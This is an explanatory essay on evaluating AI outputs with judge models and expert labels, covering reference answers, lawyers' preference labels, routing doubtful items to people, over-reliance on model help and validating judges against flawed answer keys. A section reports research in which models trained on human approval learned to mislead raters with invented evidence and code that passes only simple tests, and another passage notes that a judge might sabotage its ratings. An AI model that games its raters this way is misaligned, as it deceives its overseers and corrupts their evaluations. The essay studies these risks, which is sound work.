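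References still helped weaker judges a lot. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", cheap models that return a probability without writing out any reasoning. Without a reference, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. With a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to GPT-5.6's own accuracy. A related test used one reference to grade 16 answers to the same question. Grading all 16 with a decision model called Jev cost about half a cent, including the reference, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. No expert wrote these references, and a mistake by GPT-5.6 could mislead every judge that used them.

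References did not always help. On RewardBench 2, which tests more than factual correctness, the strongest decision model scored 87.0% when it only compared the answers with each other and 81.8% when it checked them against a reference.

An expert's reference can make a strong judge worse. Suppose a judge alone is right on 95% of questions, and the expert's references are right on 90%. If the judge follows every reference, its accuracy falls to 90%. GPT-5's tendency to follow references in Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is a real risk. The references still help on questions the judge would get wrong, but someone has to identify those questions.

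## What expert preference labels are worth when a model judges better

Experts who choose between answers raise the same difficulty as experts who write references, because someone has to find the questions on which they improve the result. Suppose a judge model is right on 95% of pairs and costs a cent per verdict, while an expert is right on 85% and costs $20. On these invented figures, a developer who drops the expert gets better labels for a two-thousandth of the price. The figures exaggerate the price gap for some tasks, but on CodePrefBench a judge model cost about a hundredth as much as three programmers paid the minimum wage.

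This argument against buying expert labels depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false: that a label records whether an answer is correct, that a less accurate rater can't add useful information, that the judge is more accurate on every kind of item as well as on average, and that expert and judge mistakes do equal harm when a developer trains a model on them.

### Correctness and what practitioners want

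A test suite can show that a judge model recognises working code better than programmers do, but not which of two working functions programmers would rather maintain. For labels of that kind, the programmers' own choices are the correct answers, which the judge has to predict. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), describes human preferences as an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI.

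That holds for practitioners as a group, but a single practitioner may disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of lawyers would prefer a short memo to a long one. A lawyer chosen at random then gives the majority's answer 70% of the time, and a judge model that has learned the majority's preference can give it more often. The developer still needs lawyers to find out what the majority prefers and to notice when that changes, but may not need a lawyer to label every pair of memos.

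In some fields, one expert's preference is a poor predictor of another's. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked research reports, mostly on computer science, by overall quality. Each comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of preferences. An automatic score, which a judge model computed from the reports' coverage, relevance and citations, agreed with the experts on 51.6%. The score predicted an expert's preference almost as well as another expert did, though neither predicted it well. The experts' assessments also depended on how deeply they knew the topic, so a label from an expert in computer science may differ from one by a specialist in the specific question.

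### Lawyers choosing between memos

The best data on how to collect such preferences come from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, under instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

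On some tasks, a lawyer compared the three answers in pairs. On others, the lawyer scored each answer against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
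| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference between the methods looks much larger in the correlations than in the single comparisons, because pooling removes individual mistakes. The lawyers made about 17 choices for each task and pair of quality levels. If each choice matches the intended order 66.9% of the time and the lawyers' errors are independent, a majority of 17 matches it about 93% of the time. The pooled choices actually put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order. A buyer can therefore rank three systems well with mediocre labels, but a model trained on each label separately would learn from labels that contradict the intended order about a third of the time.

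Adding lawyers would not necessarily fix the rubrics. Pooling brings the average score closer to whatever the rubric measures, which may not be the quality the researchers varied. In about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons, the better and worse answers earned the same points.

The intended order is a weak answer key, however, because the better answers were also longer. Choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the "excellent" ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

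If a longer answer gains as much from its length as a shorter one loses, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance for the "excellent" answer. At equal length, they would then choose that answer about 57% of the time. They may have used length as a shortcut, since they spent only about two minutes on a choice. But a longer memo can also contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten answers may have been better. The labels accurately record the lawyers' quick choices, but it is much less certain that they show which memo would serve a client better.

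Eight judge models compared the same answers, and seven matched the intended order more often than the lawyers did. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 59.9%. These scores don't establish that the models judged better than the experts, because a program that counted words would have outscored all of them. The researchers tested answers with reversed lengths only on people. A Claude model might also recognise what another Claude model had been trying to write.

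Differences by experience make the result even harder to interpret. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice matched the intended order 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. If the intended order is right, a developer who pays extra for senior lawyers gets worse labels. But if senior lawyers have good reasons to dislike the longer memos, their labels contain information that is missing from the labels of junior lawyers and most of the judge models.

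### What a less accurate rater can add

For labels of correctness, adding a less accurate rater to the most accurate one can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes.

Suppose a judge model is right 90% of the time and an expert 75% of the time, with independent errors and two possible verdicts. They agree on 70% of items, and their shared verdict is right on 96% of those. When they disagree, the judge is right three times out of four, so the developer should never let this one expert overrule it. Still, the disagreements are worth a closer look because they cover 30% of the items but contain 75% of the judge's mistakes.

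Three such experts can overrule the judge. Their majority vote is right only 84% of the time, less often than the judge. But when all three disagree with the judge, the odds that they are right are

(0.10 × 0.75³) / (0.90 × 0.25³) = 3 to 1

This happens on 5.6% of items. Following the experts on those items and the judge on the rest raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%.

The value of expert labels depends on the experts' errors being independent of the judge's. If the experts are wrong wherever the judge is wrong, they never correct it, however many the developer hires. In the BrainBench study, the items that neuroscientists found difficult differed from those that were difficult for the models, which suggests that experts can sometimes correct errors that a second model can't.

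### Sending the doubtful items to people

Hiring three experts for every item is expensive. It is cheaper to ask them only about items the judge is unsure about. In the invented figures below, a judge and an expert each give verdicts on 1,000 answers.

| Judge's confidence | Answers | Judge right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 760 (95%) | 648 (81%) |
| Low | 200 | 140 (70%) | 152 (76%) |
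| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

The judge is ten points better overall, but the expert is better on the 200 doubtful answers. Using the judge for the other 800 and the expert for those 200 gives 760 + 152 = 912 correct verdicts, 12 more than the judge alone. At $20 a verdict, the expert costs $4,000, or about $333 for each additional correct verdict. Having the expert judge everything would cost $20,000 and give 100 fewer correct verdicts than the judge alone. If the expert were right on only 70% of the doubtful answers, using the expert for them would gain nothing.

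Jain and colleagues tested this method on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, the answer key was the majority verdict of three people with training in fact-checking. The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. They had no special training in the task, so the study compares a model with crowd workers, not with experts.

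The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. Its answer was the most common verdict among the remaining runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave this verdict. If 31 of 50 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.62.

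People working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, averaging 5.5 people per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time, and the model was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers then sent every sentence with a confidence of 0.62 or less to the people. The figures below for the confident sentences can be calculated from the others.

| Sentences | Number | Model right | People's majority right |
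|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the model gave alone. The gain was statistically significant, but Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably slightly too high.

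More than half of the model's mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. Routing doesn't catch those mistakes, and raising the cut-off to catch them would send people many sentences that the model judges better than they do. People may also have done better on the low-confidence sentences partly because of the answer key. Crowd workers and trained fact-checkers may read an ambiguous sentence the same way, and the model's different reading would then count as an error.

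### Help that makes raters worse

The researchers next gave people the model's help on the doubtful sentences. Different groups saw different parts of its output, from search results alone to a full explanation with a verdict. The table compares five of the ten conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other averages.

| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
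|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

People who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong. They relied on it too much, and where it was wrong they did worse than people without help. Adding the model's confidence to the full explanation didn't prevent this over-reliance, and showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused it. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm.

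Of the nine kinds of help tested, only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine tests, one such result could be luck, but a larger follow-up experiment supports it. The majority vote of people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and combining their verdicts with the model's confident ones raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

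Some of that gain may have come from practice, since anyone from the earlier experiments could take part. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly worse. A developer who tests a form of help on new raters may therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

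### Physicians who see the model's answer

Professional training does not prevent over-reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of a model called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it cited in support. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice and could then change their own answer.

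The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA's accuracy on these decisions, calculated from the published counts, was 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored almost five points higher by copying it every time. By contrast, the specialists who audited disputed claims in the DeepFact study did better than they would have by always deferring to the agent.

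How the physicians rated the citations was closely related to whether they took CORA's advice.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when this happened.

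The numbers are small, and the experiment did not vary the citations, so it can't show that they caused the change. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to find its citations convincing. The study also had no group that reconsidered each question without help, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from reconsidering alone.

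An assisted expert's verdict contains some of the model's. To a label buyer who already has a judge, it may therefore be worth less than an unaided verdict, even when it is more accurate, as it was here. Three experts who read the same wrong answer with the same plausible citation can all make the same mistake. The calculation in which three experts overruled a judge assumed that their errors were independent, so it would then fail. If the help comes from the judge itself, combining the experts' verdicts with the judge's also counts the judge's verdict twice.

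Chanda and colleagues recorded each expert's answer before showing the model's. This preserves the expert's independent label. The answer an expert revises after seeing the model's can still be useful, but a developer who receives only the revised answer can't tell how much of it came from the expert.

### When training exploits the rater's mistakes

Two raters with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a model in training. Suppose a judge accepts false answers that cite an invented study. If such answers make up 2% of its test, the judge loses only two points of accuracy. But a model trained on rewards from this judge may learn to invent studies in most of its answers, and the judge's accuracy on those answers will be far lower than its test score. Human raters have weaknesses that a model can exploit in the same way.

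The best-known experiment on this problem is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People judged the models' answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The training rewards came from other sources, which the table lists along with how often people accepted a wrong answer.

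| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model trained on untimed human judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made people approve more answers but barely increased the number of correct ones. The story model learned to support wrong choices with consistent arguments and invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried. In one example, people accepted a program that passed 26.8% of the full test suite, although they had easily found the fault in an earlier program that passed 58.3%.

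A later replication attempt has considerably weakened the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

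Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, used a newer model and made a few other changes. The model also no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, it learned little, but it still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't learn to be more accurate, but it may not fully explain why that model learned to mislead.

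The replication covered only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper did not mention it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward deception, but the original figures are now poor evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training. The figures fit the narrower claim that a rater who can't check an answer will reward one that sounds right, which applies to judge models as much as to people.

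### Whether to keep buying expert labels

The case for no longer collecting expert labels is strongest when the labels record whether an answer is correct. In the DeepFact study, specialists working alone caught too few errors in their own fields to do better than rejecting every claim. Raters did not prefer the critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT to CriticGPT's own. Current model judges make few mistakes on benchmarks such as JudgeBench, so experts would find little to correct.

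Even Google DeepMind's favourable results took a lot of labour. At the pace of the unaided raters, judging the 280 doubtful sentences took about 61 hours and produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the model alone, or about two hours of work per additional correct verdict. Specialists charge far more than crowd workers, and in two hours a specialist could write a reference answer or part of a test suite that could be used to evaluate many later models.

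The best evidence for continuing to collect human labels comes from the same experiment. People who were much less accurate than the model still raised its accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they saw evidence without a verdict. These corrections may matter more to a developer who trains on the labels than their small share of the total suggests, because they remove some of the mistakes that training could exploit. Jain and colleagues also argue that a model may find it harder to fool people and judge models together than to fool either alone, and that developers shouldn't fully trust a judge that might learn to sabotage its ratings. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them.

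A model judge can't learn what lawyers want without evidence from lawyers, so some preference labels have to be bought. JudgmentBench suggests asking several lawyers to make quick choices if the aim is to rank systems, and checking whether they are just picking the longer answer. It gives much less support to paying for one lawyer's choice on each of thousands of pairs.

Buying expert labels of correctness in bulk is hard to justify where a judge has been more accurate on similar items. It is better to buy fewer, unaided expert verdicts on items where the judge is unsure, provided that experts are more accurate than the judge on those items. Google DeepMind found that crowd workers were more accurate on such items than a model released in 2024. It is unknown how large this advantage would be for specialists over a current judge.

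## How to validate a judge that may be better than the key

Developers usually approve a judge model by checking how often it agrees with experts. If the judge is more accurate than the experts, this check lowers its score each time it correctly disagrees with them.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe an extreme case. Several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the key is right and on some questions where the key is wrong. The best model is right most often where the key is wrong, so it disagrees with the key most often and gets the lowest score. Real rankings don't reverse so neatly, but they can still be badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the order of the ten leading models changed considerably.

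### The alternative annotator test

The earlier discussion of expert panels mentioned a test that scores a judge and one expert against the remaining experts. Calderon and colleagues designed it to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the person left out, and how many gave the same label as the model.
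3. Credit the item to whichever of the two matched more of them. If they tie, credit both.
4. Work out the share of items credited to the person and to the model. Subtract a cost allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more.
5. Use a significance test to check whether the model's share is higher than what remains of the person's. If it is, the model wins against that person.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

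Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. For example, if an expert's share is 90%, the model's share must be significantly above 70%.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the best-known argument for judge models. On 77% of MT-Bench items, GPT-4o matched the other annotators at least as well as the person left out did, but it won against none of the three experts. This may be due more to the data than to GPT-4o. Each expert had labelled only 82 items on average, and a typical item had two annotators, so leaving one out left a single person to compare with.

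### What a pass proves

The models passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset when it was below 0.05.

The invented panel of three experts, each 85% accurate, shows how generous 0.2 can be. If the judge's accuracy is *q* and its errors are independent of theirs, the expected gap between an expert's share and the judge's is

gap = (2 × 0.85 − 1) × (0.85 − q) = 0.7 × (0.85 − q)

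An allowance of 0.2 therefore covers a difference in accuracy of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 percentage points. Given enough items, a judge that is 57% accurate would pass. On 100 items, it would need to be considerably more accurate because the significance test requires a margin, but it could still be clearly less accurate than the experts. If the allowance reflects what the saving is worth, a pass means the model's labels are close enough to the experts' to justify the saving.

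Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low. When most items have the same label, a judge may pass largely by giving that label. In one task, the annotators' majority gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source, and Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top marks, passed. Giving more weight to items with rare labels reduces this problem.

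Even with no allowance, the test can't show that a judge is better than the whole panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge scores best on their test by copying the panel's majority vote. In the invented panel, that vote is right 93.9% of the time, yet a judge that copied it would get a perfect score. A flawless judge would score slightly lower, because it would lose to every expert whenever all three were wrong. That happens on only 0.3% of items if the experts' errors are independent, but if they shared a misconception that affected 10% of items, the flawless judge would lose on all of those.

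To establish that a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing both with labels known to be true and setting the allowance to zero. Counting how many people the model beats is then more informative than comparing averages. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

### What a few true labels can buy

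A developer can correct a judge's pass rate with a small number of true labels. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers by a new model and passes 82% of them. The developer then establishes the truth for a random 200 and finds that 90% are correct, while the judge passed 83% of the same 200. Adding the seven-point difference to 82% gives a corrected estimate of 89%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is poor.

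Dorner and colleagues worked out how many true labels such a correction can save. The answer depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With any correction method that is unbiased, *n* true labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so each true label counts for at most two. A developer who would have needed 1,000 true labels still needs at least 500, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

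Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the judge is 90% accurate on right and wrong answers alike. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. Half of its rejections are therefore mistakes, and finding out which ones takes true labels. In this example *ρ*² is 0.39, so 100 true labels used with the judge are as informative as about 164 without it. The judge's accuracy alone isn't enough to work out this saving, because a judge that passed every answer would also be right on 900 of the 1,000 but would save no labels.

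The proof assumes that each answer is either correct or incorrect, that the developer chooses at random which ones to label, and that nothing else is known about where the judge goes wrong. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. That upper limit fails when judging is much easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label as useful as up to four labels.

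In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below two in nearly every case, and often well below two on MMLU. The clear exception was when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain, but not above two when the judge evaluated a model stronger than itself.

The limit concerns *true* labels. If experts supply the labels and are sometimes wrong, the correction estimates how often experts would approve of the answers, which may differ from how often the answers are correct. The limit also applies when the model under evaluation is itself a judge, so a developer who checks a new judge with an older, less accurate one can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

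### Reviewing the disagreements

Since a key may be wrong, researchers often ask someone to decide which is right when the key and the model differ. An early example is the review of SAFE, a 2024 program that splits a long answer into separate facts and checks each one with Google searches. Its developers compared it with crowd workers and examined cases where the two differed.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE wrongly concluded from repetitive search snippets that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. A crowd worker who relied on the same snippets could have made the same mistake, and a review of disagreements would then have missed it.

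Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for errors in four established datasets by finding where language models disagreed with the labels. Each item pairs two texts, and its label records whether the second is factually consistent with the first. The researchers combined the verdicts of four models on 160 items from each dataset. The combined verdict differed from the original label on 18% to 39% of the items, depending on the dataset.

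Two of the researchers then labelled the disputed items without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts, and discussed the ones they disagreed on. Going by their percentages, they sided with the models in about 84 of 182 disputes. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. It lowered the measured accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on labels from the same datasets, from 76% to 73%, perhaps because DeBERTa-v3 had learned some of the datasets' mistakes. But GPT-4 was one of the four models whose joint verdict determined which labels were reviewed. When that verdict matched the original label, Nahum and colleagues kept the label without checking it.

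Huang and colleagues did something similar when they tested DeepFact-Eval, their fact-checking agent, on older benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with supporting or refuting evidence, the agent agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After checking the disputed labels against the dataset's evidence, the researchers raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. They attribute many of the disputes to wrong labels and to ambiguous or underspecified claims. Some of the ten-point rise may therefore come from claims without a clear answer rather than claims the agent got right.

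For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished physics research calculations with known answers. GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and other tools, at first appeared to have failed several of them. Consulting the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Astra was answering the questions rather than judging other answers, but the difficulty is the same, because correct work was marked wrong against a key written by leading experts.

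*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review. On four physics benchmarks, the original graders had accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 252 questions and rejected its answers to 250. Doctoral students in physics reviewed the 250 rejections and attributed 143 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers.

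### Errors that judge and key share

Even a flawless review of the disagreements between a judge and a key misses the errors they share. The following example shows what such a review distorts and what it still gets right. Suppose the key has the wrong verdict on 100 of 1,000 items and the judge is wrong on 80, including 50 items that both get wrong.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 870 | 50 |
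| Judge wrong | 30 | 50 |

The judge and the key are both right on 870 items and both wrong on 50. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they agree on all 920. A flawless reviewer examines the other 80 and finds that the judge was right on 50 of them. The judge's score rises to 970 out of 1,000, or 97%, but its true accuracy is 92% because the score still counts the 50 shared errors as correct.

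The score before the review, 92%, was exactly right by coincidence, because the judge lost as many marks to errors in the key as it gained from errors it shared with the key. The review restored the lost marks but didn't remove the undeserved ones. A review like this always leaves the score too high by the share of items that both the judge and the key get wrong. If the judge shares more than a third of the key's errors, but not all of them, the reviewed score is less accurate than the original.

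The review correctly shows which of the two is better. The judge was right in 50 disputes and the key in 30, so the judge was right on 20 more items, which is the true difference between 92% and 90%. Items on which they agree don't affect that difference. But the revised key is unfair to everyone else. It still has 50 errors, all shared with the judge, so a new model will lose marks for answering those items correctly.

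Ansari and colleagues' study contains evidence that this happens in practice. Experts reviewed all 50 condensed matter physics questions in CMT-Benchmark and found faults in 30. Before the review, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 questions, so it had been marked correct at least once on at least 16 of the 30 faulty ones. A review limited to questions that the model always failed would have missed those. Some of the faults were missing assumptions, so the accepted answers weren't necessarily wrong.

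Shared errors are less likely when a question has many possible answers. The calculations in *TheoPhysEval* end in numbers that are hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong solution by accident. It could still match one by following the same flawed source. Many contributors had adapted problems from their published papers, which the agents could search for, and some had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

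### Sampling the agreements

The direct remedy is to review a random sample of the items on which judge and key agree. In the invented example, 50 of the 920 agreements (5.4%) are wrong. Reviewing 200 agreements would reveal about 11 errors. Applying that rate to all 920 removes about 50 points from the reviewed score of 970, which brings the estimate back to 92%.

The developer then has 280 reviews, of 80 disagreements and 200 agreements, and the estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Reviewing 280 randomly chosen items and ignoring the old key would give about 1.4 points. The old key hardly helps, as expected from Dorner and colleagues' result. Because it is less accurate than the judge, it can at most double the value of each new label, and here it increases that value by little more than a tenth.

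Which items to review depends on the purpose. Reviewing items where the judge and the key disagree is an efficient way to find errors in the key or to learn which of the two is better. A developer who only wants to know the judge's accuracy can review a random sample.

If a review of 200 agreements finds no errors, up to about 1.5% of all the agreements could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. That matters for a judge with a reported accuracy of 99%.

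### Keeping the reviewer independent

The example so far assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. A real reviewer may give in to a persuasive argument, and the judge model can usually supply one. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example wrongly sides with the judge in 10 of the 30 disputes the judge should lose. The judge then appears to win 60 disputes and lose 20, which doubles its lead over the key from two percentage points to four. This error rate is modest compared with that of the physicians in the dermatology experiment when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong answer.

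Nahum and colleagues' reviewers saw neither of the competing labels, which guards against deference to either side, but they knew that every item was disputed. Mixing disputed and agreed items in one batch would hide which items were disputed and would also provide the sample of agreements.

The doctoral students in Ansari and colleagues' review were less protected from influence, because they saw the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review before deciding what was at fault. Of the 196 questions that two students reviewed, they gave the same classification to 140, or 71%, and a third review settled the rest. Most of the conclusions may well be right, since many of the faults are easy to confirm. For example, one grader had rejected P/(3√6) even though it equals the reference solution's √6P/18. Whether a question omits a necessary assumption is more a matter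 of opinion, and the preliminary review could have influenced the students' judgment on such questions.

The same study used a better procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a set of research-level problems. For CMT-Benchmark, it asked the experts to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so the experts had to solve those problems themselves. But they could use AI tools, so even these solutions weren't necessarily independent of the models.

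A reviewer who never sees the judge's argument may miss what the key's author missed. The specialists in the DeepFact study overlooked many errors until an agent pointed to the evidence. It is better to record the reviewer's own verdict first, then show the evidence and record any change. The developer can then see how many decisions in the judge's favor came after the reviewer changed their verdict, and examine those more closely. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, quotations from sources made people more accurate, while a pair of opposing arguments did not, so quotations are safer to show.

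### Hidden items with independent keys

None of these precautions helps if the reviewers share the misconception. They will approve items that the judge and the key both got wrong, and the sample of agreements will appear to contain no errors. A developer can find out how often this happens by hiding items with independently known answers among the others. Those answers might come from running tests or from inserting errors on purpose, as with DeepFact's hidden claims.

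The same hidden items can be used to test the judge, the people who wrote the key and the reviewers, and to correct the estimate from the sample of agreements. If reviewers catch only 60% of the inserted errors, the 11 natural errors they found in 200 agreements suggest a true number of about 18. This assumes that natural and inserted errors are equally hard to find, which is doubtful because GPT-4-turbo did much better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. Natural errors that later came to light independently, such as those in a patch that programmers had to repair, are a better guide where enough of them exist.

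Hidden items remain useful after the first validation, because a key that changes whenever a model wins a dispute may gradually come to reflect that model's habits. Huang and colleagues plan to let agents review most future disputes over their benchmark, but to check the agents regularly against the hidden claims and hold a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.
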